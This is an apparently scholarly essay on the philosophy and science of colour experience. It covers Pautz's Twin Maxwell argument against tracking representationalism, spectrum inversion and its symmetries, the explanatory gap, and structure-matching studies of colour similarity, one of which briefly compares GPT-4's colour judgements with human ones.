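The views differ on what would happen if human vision changed. Suppose that everyone's brain changed so that aubergines began to look yellowish green, while their surfaces stayed the same. For Davies and Allen, aubergines would still be purple, and purple would still lie between red and blue, but people would no longer be able to see this. On McGinn's view, aubergines would become yellowish green, but purple, the quality they had lost, would still lie between red and blue. Eliminativists would say that the old and new appearances were both false.

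On the experience-based reply, purple could come to lie between yellow and green if the same reflectance-type began to cause experiences between those of yellow and green. Defenders can prevent this by stipulating that "purple is between red and blue" is about the experiences people have now, before the change. Davies thinks that the similarities among colours could not change unless the physical nature of the colours did. Anyone who agrees has reason to reject the experience-based reply without the stipulation, but still has to choose among the other replies.

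## Whether the brain shapes colour experience beyond what it detects

Suppose that humans had evolved so that aubergines caused the brain response that limes cause now, and that this response detected the reflectance-type of aubergines. It seems natural to expect that aubergines would have looked yellowish green. Tracking representationalists disagree, because they think an experience's phenomenal character depends on which external properties the brain detects, however it responds to them. Pautz tries to refute them with the internal-dependence argument, which again compares purple, blue and green.

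### How a brain state could represent a colour

Someone who hallucinates a tomato has an experience of something red and round, although nothing in front of her is red or round. Philosophers once explained this by supposing that she was aware of a mental image that really was red and round. Representationalists say instead that her experience represents redness and roundness inaccurately, just as a belief can be false.

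They then have to explain what makes a brain state represent one property rather than another. Michael Tye and Fred Dretske base their answers on the way a thermometer represents temperature. For Tye, a state represents the property that would cause it under optimal conditions, that is, when the visual system is working as it evolved to, in the surroundings it evolved for. For Dretske, a state represents the property that it has the biological function of indicating. Philosophers call both relations "tracking". In a hallucination, a state that normally tracks red, round things occurs when no such thing is present.

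In *How Can Brains in Vats Experience a Spatial World?*, Pautz finds the best support for this theory in the experience of shape. A pattern of firing nerve cells has no obvious connection with roundness on its own, but it does if round things normally cause it. People see shapes and colours together, so if tracking explains how they experience shapes, it would be odd if something quite different explained how they experience colours. For colour, the visual system tracks reflectance, so these philosophers identify colours with reflectance-types.

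The neural pattern then matters only as a means of detection. Two brains can use different patterns to detect the same reflectance-type, just as two languages can use different words for the same thing. Pautz quotes Tye's slogan that "phenomenal character is in the world". The theory is physicalist about both colours and experiences, because it treats colours as physical properties of objects and experiences as physical relations to those properties.

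### Maxwell and Twin Maxwell

Pautz imagines a man called Maxwell who looks at a purple grape, a blue ball and a green leaf. Twin Maxwell, who belongs to a human-like community that evolved differently, looks at objects with the same three reflectances. The two men have the same V4 responses to the grape and the leaf, but their responses to the ball differ. Maxwell's is more like his response to the grape, so he sorts the ball with the grape, while Twin Maxwell's is more like his response to the leaf, so he sorts it with the leaf. Yet the same reflectance-type normally causes both men's responses to the ball.

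This description leaves open how the ball looks to each of them. The argument then runs as follows:

1. Maxwell and Twin Maxwell detect the same reflectance-type when they look at the ball.
2. In actual people, the similarity of V4 responses is a good guide to how similar colours look, and the similarity of reflectances is a poor one.
3. The most reasonable conclusion is that the ball looks blue to Maxwell and greenish to Twin Maxwell.
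4. If tracking representationalism is true, the ball looks the same to both of them.
5. Therefore, tracking representationalism is false.

The structural-mismatch argument uses the same three colours, but it is about whether colours could be reflectance-types. A physicalist could answer it by finding a good measure of similarity on which blue reflectances are closer to purple ones than to green ones. Twin Maxwell could still be a problem, because the dispute about him is whether a difference in the brain can change how the ball looks even when the brain detects the same property.

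An older argument against tracking theories relies on conceivability. David Chalmers suggests that we can conceive of someone who tracks the same reflectance as Maxwell but sees green, and that such a person is therefore possible. Tye replies that people can conceive of things that are not possible.

In *Naïve Realism and the Science of Sensory Consciousness*, Pautz adds that the same style of argument would refute almost any physicalist theory, since we can just as easily conceive of two people with identical brains and different experiences. Pautz therefore stipulates only the physical facts about the twins and uses neuroscience to infer what they see.

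### Whether the twins detect the same property

When two perceivers detect different properties of a surface, tracking representationalists can say that both see it correctly, as Byrne and Hilbert say of goldfish and humans. This answer does not apply to the twins if they really detect the same property.

Whether they do depends on how Twin Maxwell's brain responds to other things. Suppose he responds to the blue ball exactly as Maxwell responds to a teal vase, and the two are otherwise alike. The ball and the vase would then cause the same response in Twin Maxwell, so his response would track a broader reflectance-type than Maxwell's. Tracking representationalists could therefore accept that the ball looks different to him than it does to Maxwell.

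Pautz can avoid this by changing more of the wiring. The following invented figures give the position of each response on a V4 hue circle, in degrees from the response to the grape:

| Object | Maxwell | Twin Maxwell |
|---|---|---|
| Purple grape | 0° | 0° |
| Blue ball | 45° | 95° |
| Teal vase | 90° | 115° |
| Green leaf | 135° | 135° |

Each object now causes its own response in both men. Maxwell's response to the ball is 45 degrees from his response to the grape and 90 from his response to the leaf. For Twin Maxwell, the distances are 95 and 40. Twin Maxwell's responses to the ball and the vase are closer together than Maxwell's, so he might confuse the two more often. Less noise in his cells could make up for that, so the case is coherent.

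It also changes only the spacing of the hues. If red is at −45 degrees for both men, purple is still on the shorter route from red to blue for Twin Maxwell. To move purple out of that position, the two men would have to differ more drastically. For example, Twin Maxwell's V4 response to the grape could fall between his responses to yellow and green things. The same reasoning would apply to such a twin.

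Tye could say that conditions are not optimal for Twin Maxwell, so his response does not represent the property that causes it. Pautz (2006), in *Sensory Awareness Is not a Wide Physical Relation*, replies by contrasting Twin Maxwell with a man whose wiring makes him treat square things as though they were round. That man would keep making mistakes, and we could reasonably say that something had gone wrong. Twin Maxwell's wiring evolved naturally and serves him as well as Maxwell's serves Maxwell. If only one set of wiring counted as optimal, humans would have been extraordinarily lucky to evolve it, since natural selection had no reason to prefer it.

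A defender of tracking could also say that what a state represents depends partly on how the creature uses it. In the 2006 version, the twins' sorting differs only slightly and in rare circumstances. In the later version, one man groups the ball with the grape and the other groups it with the leaf. This larger difference makes it more plausible that their experiences differ, but also makes it easier to argue that their brain states have different functions. The defender would still have to say which reflectance-type Twin Maxwell's state represents, if not the one that normally causes it. Unless the ball also has that reflectance-type, he would be wrong about its colour even though his vision works perfectly.

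### From a correlation to an invented case

Twin Maxwell is hypothetical, so Pautz needs a reason to extend findings about actual people to him. Pautz argues by analogy that the law of gravitation would still have held if humans had evolved to be heavier. Likewise, if brain activity determines how colours look, a small change in our evolution should not have altered the connection between the two.

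That is reasonable if V4 activity does determine how colours look, but the experiments found only a correlation. Pautz considers another explanation, suggested by the philosopher Bill Brewer, that similar surfaces may cause both similar brain responses and similar experiences. The brain responses would then match the experiences without determining their character. Pautz replies that this cannot explain the case of blue and purple, because blue and purple surfaces do not have similar reflectances.

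But whether the reflectances are similar again depends on how similarity is measured, so the internal-dependence argument is less independent of the structural-mismatch argument than it first appears.

Activity outside V4 also predicts the order of the hues. Bohon and colleagues' simulated LGN cells matched the hue circle even more closely than the V4 cells did, although the comparison favoured the simulation. If the twins' wiring differs only after the LGN, we would predict from the LGN that the ball looks the same to both. It is hard to tell from recordings of people with ordinary wiring whether this prediction or the one based on V4 is right, because activity in the LGN and V4 normally varies together.

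Pautz's second argument that the twins' colour experiences differ is based on behaviour. He finds it inconceivable that two normal people could have the same colour experiences but quite different dispositions to sort colours. This adds some support, because the simplest explanation of why Twin Maxwell puts the ball with the leaf is that they look alike to him. But the difference between the twins' judgements might arise at some stage after experience, and an appeal to inconceivability is less secure than the neuroscience it supplements.

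Other senses provide better evidence against Brewer's explanation. When someone says "da" or "ta", the vocal cords start vibrating shortly after the air is released. As this delay steadily lengthens, listeners hear "da" until it reaches about 30 milliseconds, then "ta". Pautz cites recordings by Chang and colleagues in which activity in a speech area of the brain also changed abruptly. The delay is a single quantity that increases smoothly, so it has no sudden change that could explain the one in what people hear.

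Similarly, doubling the strength of an electric shock more than doubles the pain, and the firing rates of cells in several areas of the cortex increase in proportion to the pain people report. These examples make it likely that the brain does more than pass on the structure of what it detects. But they support the claim about colour only by analogy, and colour vision could still be an exception.

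### An argument that does not need Hering

The 2006 version of the argument relies on opponent-process theory. Maxwell looks at an orange square, which activates both his red-green channel and his yellow-blue channel. The same reflectance activates only the red-green channel in Twin Maxwell. Pautz concludes that the square looks reddish yellow to Maxwell and pure red to Twin Maxwell. A purple square that activated only Twin Maxwell's red-green channel would also look pure red to him.

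Physiologists have not found cells that match the theory's two channels, which is a problem for this version of the argument. Pautz acknowledged this at the time and said that the argument did not depend on the theory. The later version indeed does not depend on it, because it needs only the claim that similar V4 responses go with similar experiences. It would still work if purple turned out to be no more of a mixture than red is.

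### Naïve realism and the colours a brain selects

Naïve realists about perception also place phenomenal character outside the head, in the objects people perceive. Pautz compares the role they give the brain to opening a window shade, since the processing reveals a quality that was already there. If Maxwell's brain and Twin Maxwell's brain respond to the same quality of the ball, both reveal it, so the ball should look the same to both men.

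Pautz's other argument against naïve realism, the one that Epstein criticises, does not involve the twins. If experience matches brain activity better than it matches external properties, naïve realists need many irregular connections between physical properties and the qualities people perceive. For example, on their view, if the same series of speech sounds had occurred before animals existed, its quality would still have jumped from "da" to "ta" at 30 milliseconds, for no physical reason. A theory that connects experiences with brain states can be simpler, because similar brain states go with similar experiences. Epstein's complaint about where researchers look still applies to colour.

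Cosson replies that a close match between experience and the brain is compatible with naïve realism. Neural activity may select which external qualities a person experiences, so changing the activity would change the experience even though the qualities are outside the head. Researchers could then learn more about an experience from neural data than from measurements of its object. When an experience and its object appear not to match, Cosson looks for a hidden match, as he did when he averaged reflectance curves.

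This applies to the twins only if the ball has more than one colour, which Allen accepts. He holds that a single reflectance can give rise to several colours, and that the visual system as a whole, including processing after the retina, selects which of them a perceiver sees, so Maxwell sees the ball's blue while Twin Maxwell sees its green.

Pautz objects that we can imagine another twin to whom the ball looks yellow, and another for every other colour, so the ball would have to have all of them. Allen also needs to explain how the selection works. Both twins' responses have the same normal causes, so causation alone cannot connect one response with blue and the other with green. Allen's reply keeps colours outside the head, but if every surface has every colour, a grape looks purple mainly because of how the brain responds to it.

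Other naïve realists, including Heather Logue and Ori Beck, say that the twins perceive the same colour in different ways. Pautz objects that if we switched between the two experiences, different colours would seem to fill the same round area. If we instead saw the ball first with a mild headache and then with a severe one, our experience would change but the colour that seems to fill the area would not. The objection is convincing because a theory of colour experience should explain both why the two experiences differ and why the ball seems to have a different colour in each.

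### Physicalism without tracking

If the internal-dependence argument succeeds, it refutes the theory that experience consists in tracking external properties, but not physicalism about experience. The simplest alternative is that types of experience are identical with types of brain state, as Ned Block, Brian McLaughlin and Papineau believe. On this view, the twins can have different experiences when they look at the ball because their brain states differ, and nothing non-physical is involved.

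Pautz agrees that the brain determines what experience is like but thinks that this identity theory has trouble explaining experiences of shape. Pautz imagines a brain that formed by chance, has always been in a vat, and happens to be in the same state as the brain of someone looking at a tomato. According to the identity theory, this brain has the same experience as that person, an experience of something round. But no round thing has ever affected this brain, and the neural pattern need not be round. Identity theorists must either explain how the pattern represents roundness or deny that such an experience has to represent anything.

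On another theory, colours are dispositions to cause neural responses. The ball is disposed to cause one response in people like Maxwell and another in people like his twin, so each man could be right about its colour. But it is hard to explain how their experiences represent these dispositions. Tracking cannot explain this, because the ball's reflectance causes Maxwell's response, and the disposition to cause that response is not a further cause of it. Pautz reports that Sydney Shoemaker, who defends a theory of this kind, admitted that he had "no fully satisfactory answer".

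Cohen suggests that whatever allows people to think about such dispositions could also allow vision to represent them. Pautz replies that people think about them by combining words such as "neural state" and "population", and that vision has no such vocabulary. This is a good reply to Cohen, but someone could still find a different explanation of how vision could represent them.

On a compromise view, brain states and the properties they track determine experience together. The twins' experiences would then differ because one of the two factors differs. Pautz objects that nobody has proposed a rule for calculating which colour a person experiences from the two factors, the way physicists calculate a combined force from its components. He also sees no evidence that the external factor makes any difference once the brain's response is fixed.

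In Pautz's own theory, experiences still represent colours as being on the surfaces of things, but the brain determines which colours they represent. He does not think this relation of representing can be defined in physical terms, but he says physicalists can accept a version of the theory in which people represent colours because of the physical state of their brains. The main drawback of this non-reductive physicalism is that it may have to treat the connection between a given V4 pattern and purple, for example, as a basic fact with no further explanation.

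Pautz also concludes that nothing is coloured, but this needs a further argument. He thinks that if the brain determines which colours we represent, it would be an inexplicable coincidence if objects had those colours independently of us. Speaks (2022), in *Pautz on the laws of appearance, internalism, and color realism*, doubts that this follows, because we would not give up the belief that 2 + 2 = 4 if we discovered that the brain alone determines how we represent numbers. Speaks allows that a poor match between experiences and external properties might be evidence against objects being coloured, but points out that this would be a separate argument. Someone could therefore reject tracking and still identify purple with a reflectance-type, but would have to explain why humans, whose wiring is one of many possible kinds, represent the right reflectance-type.

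In *A Defense of Holistic Representationalism*, Berger accepts that the twins have different experiences but denies that this requires an irreducible relation. He develops a theory of David Rosenthal's in which researchers arrange colours in a "quality space" according to how readily a creature can tell them apart. On this theory, the creature's perceptual states have a matching arrangement, and each state represents the colour in the corresponding position. Since Twin Maxwell treats the ball as more like the leaf than like the grape, the ball has a different position in his quality space than in his twin's, and it looks different to him.

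Berger considers the objection that this verdict about the twins is just an intuition. He answers that our ordinary descriptions of what creatures experience already depend on what they can discriminate. His theory therefore depends less on V4 than Pautz's argument does. If two people discriminated all colours in exactly the same way but had different V4 patterns, Berger would say that their colour experiences were the same, whereas an identity theorist could say they were different.

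## How much of colour experience its structure can explain

Pautz and Berger both connect how a colour looks with its position among other colours. If neuroscientists worked out exactly why the brain's response to purple falls between its responses to red and blue, they would have explained why purple looks more like red and blue than like green. Some philosophers think this would still not explain why purple looks the way it does, because a different quality could have had the same position.

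### The explanatory gap

The philosopher Joseph Levine named this kind of problem the explanatory gap in *Materialism and Qualia* (1983). He started from Saul Kripke's argument about statements such as "Pain is the firing of C-fibres", which identifies a sensation with activity in a type of nerve fibre. Kripke held that such a statement, if true, could not have been false. Yet we seem able to imagine pain without C-fibres, and Kripke used this to argue against materialism, the view that the mind is physical.

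Levine draws a more modest conclusion in *On Leaving Out What It's Like*. He argues that what we can imagine depends on what we know, so pain might still be the firing of C-fibres, but that this would leave something unexplained. In a passage that Polger and Sufka quote, he says that nothing about the firing seems to make it "naturally 'fit'" the feeling of pain any more than some other feeling. Similarly, nothing about a pattern of activity in V4 seems to make it fit the experience of purple rather than orange.

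Other scientific identities do not leave this kind of gap. Unwin gives the example of carbon, whose atoms have six protons. Asking why they don't have seven amounts to asking why carbon is not nitrogen, and there is nothing to explain. But if a scientist reports that people see purple whenever V4 is in a certain state, it seems reasonable to ask why that state goes with purple.

Hardin thinks the gap is narrower than it looks. Hues differ systematically, whereas if each were a simple quality with no structure, any hue could go with any brain state. He argues that physiology can explain many of the differences. Opponent-process theory, for example, offers an explanation of why purple looks mixed and one particular red looks pure. The evidence for that theory is weak, but Hardin's strategy would work just as well with other neural differences that matched the differences among hues.

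### Inverting the spectrum

We can test Hardin's claim by asking whether the hues could swap places without changing their structure. In *Spectrum Inversion*, Ross describes two people called Nonvert and Invert. A ripe strawberry looks red to Nonvert but looks to Invert the way a lime looks to Nonvert. Their other colour experiences differ just as systematically. Both call the strawberry "red", and nothing else they say or do reveals the difference.

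Ned Block's version takes place within one person's life. You have an operation that swaps how red and green look to you, so strawberries now look green. You relearn the colour words until you use them as effortlessly as before, but you remember that strawberries used to look different. Then amnesia removes that memory. You now talk and act as you did before the operation, yet it seems that strawberries still look to you the way limes once did.

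If an inversion can leave every similarity unchanged, the similarities cannot explain why strawberries look red rather than green. Levine thinks such cases illustrate the explanatory gap but do not refute materialism. Block and Sydney Shoemaker also accept that inversions are possible, but they identify the character of colour experience with something in the brain. David Chalmers concludes from such cases that materialism is false.

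### Counting the possible inversions

A plain circle of evenly spaced hues allows any number of inversions. Turning it by 45 degrees would make purple things look red, red things look orange, and so on. Reflecting it could make purple things look red and red things look purple. Every hue would keep the same distances from the others, so someone with either inversion would still place purple things between red things and blue things.

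Hering's distinctions rule out most of these changes. Suppose that red, yellow, green and blue are unique hues a quarter-turn apart, with red opposite green and yellow opposite blue. An inversion must then replace unique hues with unique hues and keep opposites opposite. Red things could take on any of the four unique hues, which fixes how green things look, and yellow things could then take on either of the two hues that remain. That gives 4 × 2 = 8 possibilities, which are the symmetries of a square:

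| Change | Red things look | Yellow things look | Green things look | Blue things look | Purple things look |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Red | Yellow | Green | Blue | Purple |
| Quarter-turn | Yellow | Green | Blue | Red | Orange |
| Half-turn | Green | Blue | Red | Yellow | Yellow-green |
| Three-quarter turn | Blue | Red | Yellow | Green | Blue-green |
| Red and green swap | Green | Yellow | Red | Blue | Blue-green |
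| Yellow and blue swap | Red | Blue | Green | Yellow | Orange |
| Red and yellow swap, green and blue swap | Yellow | Red | Blue | Green | Yellow-green |
| Red and blue swap, yellow and green swap | Blue | Green | Yellow | Red | Purple |

Purple things don't look red in any of these cases, because purple is a binary hue and red is a unique one. But an even purple looks the same in the last case as in the first, even though red and blue have swapped places. Only the uneven purples change, with reddish ones looking bluish and vice versa.

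Differences in lightness rule out more of the eight. A vivid yellow is much lighter than a vivid blue, so if the two hues traded places, a blueberry would look lighter than a lemon. No other vivid hue is as light as yellow. If that means yellow things must keep looking yellow, only two cases remain, one with no change and one in which red and green swap, making aubergines look blue-green.

The vision scientist Stephen Palmer argued in 1999 that differences in lightness do not completely rule out an undetectable inversion. An inversion could swap black with white as well as yellow with blue, so that the lemon would still look lighter than the blueberry. He thought a red-green swap was more plausible, since vivid red and vivid green do not differ greatly in lightness. Justin Broackes replies that they differ enough for people to notice, so this inversion would also have to swap black and white,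 and people would notice that too. Unwin gives a reason to agree with Broackes about black and white, which is that very intense light is painfully bright but nobody can imagine a painfully dark sensation.

Purple is another obstacle to a red-green swap. People can distinguish more steps between red and blue than between yellow and green. Swapping red and green would move this wide range of purples to where the blue-greens should be, and anyone could detect the inversion by counting the steps. Unwin warns that such counts may depend on how vivid each hue can become. If so, an inversion that changed the vividness could also change the counts.

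A few people may have the biology for a red-green swap. In some red-green colour-blind people, the M-cones contain the pigment normally found in the L-cones, and in others the L-cones contain the M-cone pigment. Someone who inherited both abnormalities would have the two pigments swapped, a condition called pseudonormal vision. Nobody has found a case, but Palmer thinks there should be some. With the subtractions used earlier, such a person's red-green signal for the even purple would be −0.3, the signal for blue-green, instead of +0.3.

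Ross points out that this would not settle how purple looks to that person. The conclusion that it looks blue-green assumes that internal physical properties determine the character of experience. Tracking representationalists reject that assumption and could say that purple looks purple to people with either arrangement of pigments.

### If the unique hues are not special

This way of counting the inversions assumes that Hering's four hues are special, but experiments have cast doubt on that. If no hue differs in kind from the rest, the rule against replacing purple with red no longer holds, and an evenly spaced circle again allows any rotation or reflection.

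Real hues, however, are not evenly spaced, and they differ in how light and vivid they can be. Those differences might still make every inversion detectable, but we would then have to rule out swapping purple and red by measuring the differences, rather than by noting that purple is a mixture and red is not.

Choosing a different set of four hues has less effect. If purple, orange, lime and teal were the pure hues, they would form the same square turned by 45 degrees, with the same eight symmetries. Red and purple still could not trade places, because purple would be pure and red would be mixed.

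It is also possible that Hering chose the right hues but was wrong to arrange them in a square. In the colour space that Bohon and colleagues used, the gaps are 56 degrees from red to yellow, 69 from yellow to green, 99 from green to blue and 136 from blue back to red. No two gaps are equal, so no rotation or reflection maps the set of unique hues onto itself, even ignoring lightness. The eight symmetries therefore apply to an idealised version of Hering's theory.

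### Unfamiliar qualities in the same positions

If the structure of colour turns out to have no symmetries, any rearrangement of the familiar hues would be noticeable. But another creature might still have a set of qualities that no human has experienced, related to one another exactly as our hues are. One of these qualities, though not purple, would lie between two others just as purple lies between red and blue.

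Maps show why asymmetry cannot rule this out. Unwin quotes Austen Clark, who explains that multidimensional scaling can reconstruct a map of the United States from a table of distances between its cities. If we already know that the dots on the map are American cities, we can use the irregular layout to work out which dot is which. But if the towns of another country happened to be the same distances apart, the method would produce the same map.

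Levine argued against Hardin that we could conceive of a cool red or a warm green. Hardin would call a cool red a contradiction in terms, because warmth seems essential to how red looks. Unwin mostly agrees with Hardin about red, but allows that whatever is left of redness without its warmth might combine with coolness to make a new hue. He finds a yellow more vivid than any we can see much less strange, because it would only extend a familiar scale. Our failure to imagine a cool red is therefore some evidence that hue and warmth are connected, but weaker evidence that no creature could experience one.

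Block and Shoemaker also object to relying on the irregularities of human colour vision. Other creatures might have a perfectly symmetrical colour space, and we could still ask why their colours look as they do. An explanation that works only because human yellow is light would not apply to them.

### Connections without reduction

Unwin accepts Levine's point that asymmetries alone do not explain how colours look, but he thinks colour science can still offer "illuminating connections, not reductions". A reduction would let us deduce facts about colour experience from facts about the brain. Unwin asks for less because we are often satisfied with explanations that fall short of reduction. For example, the intensity of light and its perceived brightness are different quantities, and nobody has reduced one to the other, yet nobody wonders whether a lamp looks dimmer to other people when it looks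 brighter to us.

Unwin argues that people find an undetectable inversion easy to take seriously only for hue, not for loudness, pain or the difference between sweet and bitter, because hue's internal structure is hard to recognise. He compares hue with the timbre of a musical note, which also seems indescribable at first. But a synthesiser can produce timbre from adjustable settings, and musicians can often tell from the settings what a new sound will be like.

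Unwin sketches a similar set of controls for hue. One has the value 1 for a unique hue and 2 for a binary one. Another runs from warm (1) to cool (−1), and a third runs from "sharp" or "citrusy" (1) to its opposite (−1):

| Hue | Unique or binary | Warmth | Sharpness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Orange | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Yellow | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Yellow-green | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Green | 1 | −1 | 1 |
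| Blue-green | 2 | −1 | 0 |
| Blue | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Purple | 2 | 0 | −1 |

Purple has the same sharpness as red and blue, and its warmth is halfway between theirs. The controls allow 2 × 3 × 3 = 18 combinations. Eight describe hues that humans can see, and the other ten might be impossible or might describe hues that humans cannot see.

The numbers explain how purple looks only if "warm" and "sharp" mean something. Without those labels, warmth and sharpness are two axes of a square, which again has all eight of its symmetries. The remaining control, which marks whether a hue is binary, adds nothing, since a hue is binary exactly when its warmth or sharpness is zero. The explanation therefore depends on the links with touch and taste. If the brain activity for red had something in common with the activity for felt warmth, we would have some idea why red looks the way it does and not the way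 green does.

Unwin admits that there is little evidence of such neural links, and that people may call red warm simply because fire and other hot things are red. In *The Language of Colour*, he also argues that we need the neurology even to understand fully what it means to call red a warm colour. His proposal describes what a good explanation would look like, but he doesn't yet have one.

Levine could also object that Unwin has changed the question. Finding enough connections might make inverted hues seem as far-fetched as inverted loudness, but people can stop worrying about a question without having answered it. Horst (2005), in *Modeling, Localization and the Explanation of Phenomenal Properties*, takes a similar middle position but thinks an explanatory gap remains. He concludes that vision science can explain some facts about how things appear, but not why seeing them feels like anything.

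Others want the full reduction, in which colour sensations are identical with patterns of activity in opponent cells. *Chimerical colors* defends this identity and derives predictions about experience from it, to answer the complaint that the match was found only after the fact. Successful predictions would be good evidence that the sensations and the activity are reliably connected. But Chalmers, who thinks that basic laws connect brain states with non-physical experiences, could make the same predictions from those laws.

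### Matching colours without names

Some researchers have begun to compare people's colour structures directly. Such comparisons usually assume that a purple chip in one person's data corresponds to the same chip in another's, which makes it impossible to discover that the chip occupies a different position for each of them. Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2025) used a method without this assumption in *Is my “red” your “red”?*.

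Suppose one group of people puts purple and blue 1 unit apart, blue and green 2 apart, and purple and green 3 apart. Another group's data contain three unlabelled colours, with X and Y 2 apart, Y and Z 1 apart, and X and Z 3 apart. The only exact match makes X green, Y blue and Z purple. If blue were equally far from purple and green in both groups, the mirror-image match, with purple and green swapped, would fit just as well. The method therefore needs asymmetries for the same reason that Hardin's argument does.

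Kawakita and colleagues collected online judgements of how different pairs of colours looked. The participants were 426 people with typical colour vision and 257 who reported being colour-blind, which the researchers checked with an online test. There were 93 colours and 4,371 possible pairs, counting each colour paired with itself. Since nobody judged more than 162 pairs, the researchers combined people into groups of 128 and matched the structures of whole groups. They repeated each type of comparison with 20 random pairs of groups:

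| Groups compared | Correct colour was the best match | Correct colour was among the top five |
|---|---|---|
| Typical with typical | 51% | 94% |
| Colour-blind with colour-blind | 57% | 95% |
| Typical with colour-blind | 3.8% | 11.7% |
| Expected by chance | 1.1% | 5.4% |

The failure to match typical with colour-blind groups is informative because an ordinary comparison would have made them look fairly alike. In one example, the two groups' judgements had a correlation of 0.66 when the researchers paired the colours by label. The researchers think the matching failed because colour-blind people judge reds and greens to be similar.

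These results are evidence against some inversions. Suppose that the same similarities hold among everyone's experiences, but that purple things look blue-green to most people in one typical group and not in the other. If the structure has no symmetries, the groups' judgements should differ, and the method should match purple with the wrong colour. The high rate of correct or nearly correct matches makes such a difference between groups unlikely. The results are much weaker evidence about individuals, as the researchers acknowledge in a University of Tokyo press release. They estimate that each person would have to make more than 4,000 judgements before the method could match two people reliably.

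The experiment cannot rule out an inversion that preserves every similarity, or a set of unfamiliar qualities with the same structure as ours, because the judgements would be the same in either case. Kawakita and colleagues therefore treat matching structure as necessary for matching experience but not sufficient. For example, large language models can produce colour similarities that match those of people with typical vision, but Kawakita and colleagues do not conclude from this that the models are conscious. In *Gromov–Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures*, GPT-4 matched the colour-blind participants on only about 1 per cent of colours. By this measure, GPT-4 is more like people with typical vision than colour-blind people are, even though colour-blind people certainly experience colours.

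A study described in Kyoto University's *Do you see what I see?* (2025) has the same limitation, because it compared the structures of people's colour experiences. BBC Science Focus' *We finally know whether people see colours differently, scientists say* reports its finding that young children's colour experience is almost the same as adults', with little difference between Japanese and Chinese children. The results suggest that people don't need much schooling to place purple between red and blue, but the children's purple could still differ from the adults' in some way that leaves its similarities to other colours unchanged.

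Comparing brains does not solve the problem. Science News' *Your red is my red, at least to our brains* describes an experiment in which Michael Bannert and Andreas Bartels recorded the brain activity of 15 people looking at reds, greens and yellows. They could use activity patterns shared across people to predict which colour a person was seeing. But Bartels says the results cannot show how it feels to see red.

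### If relations are all there is

These limits all hold only if two experiences could have the same relations to other experiences and still differ. Structuralists about experience deny this, because they hold that the phenomenal character of an experience consists entirely in its relations to other experiences. On this view, to look purple is just to look more like red and blue than like green, to look darker than yellow, and so on for every other relation. Any quality that had all of purple's relations would be purple, so the idea of unfamiliar qualities in the same positions makes no sense.

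Clark developed a theory of this kind for colour. He uses similarity judgements to locate each quality in a space. He argues that if the space has enough asymmetries to fit the brain's structure in only one way, scientists can explain each quality by explaining its position, which would leave no explanatory gap.

The main objection, which Unwin raises, is that structuralist theories describe the form of colour experience but not its content, which is what we wanted to understand. Ross similarly says that explaining how experiences resemble one another might not account for the individual experiences. Unwin adds that if Clark were right, he would also have explained why brain processes produce any consciousness at all. Similarities seem insufficient to explain that, since an unconscious physical duplicate of a person would make all the same judgements.

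Structuralists can reply that their critics have never described the content that is supposed to be missing. When people try to say how purple looks, they compare it with other colours, or with warmth, sound or taste. This is a fair challenge, but it shows only that people *describe* purple through its relations. We also usually describe a town by how far it is from other places, even though the town does not consist of those distances.

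Shoemaker takes a middle position. He explains the similarities between colour experiences by what the experiences do, including how they affect beliefs and behaviour, and identifies each quality with a property of the brain. This allows inversions and keeps physicalism, but the explanatory gap reappears, because we can ask why a particular brain property goes with purple.

Another difficulty is that the orientations of a line also form a circle, since turning a line by 180 degrees brings it back to where it started. If relations among hues were all that mattered, an evenly spaced hue circle could not be distinguished from a circle of orientations. Structuralists can answer by adding more relations. Kawakita and colleagues suggest that comparisons across the senses would distinguish each experience better from others, and *Out of sight but not out of mind* (1999) argues that colour experience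 depends on relations outside the colour space as well as inside it.

Paßler and Doerig (2024), in *Neurophenomenal Structuralism and the Role of Computational Context*, reach a similar conclusion about the brain. Some structuralists expect neural activity to mirror the structure of experience and look for the brain area that matches it best. Paßler and Doerig argue that a match can be accidental, just as an ant's trail in the sand might happen to resemble Winston Churchill. The brain must also use the structure, so that similarities in the activity affect which colours a person judges to be alike. V4's ring of hues is therefore a better candidate if later areas use its layout, which recordings of the ring alone cannot establish.

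Adding relations to the structure also makes it harder for two people to share an experience. Allen points out in *Recent claims we all see the same colors are mistaken* that a single difference in a structure changes relationships throughout it. If purple is only its relations to every other colour, someone who sees red slightly differently must also see purple, green and blue differently. No two people's structures match exactly, so on a strict version of structuralism no two people have ever had the same experience of purple. Structuralists can avoid this conclusion by saying that experiences are as similar as their positions, but they then need a way to measure how similar two positions are in different structures.
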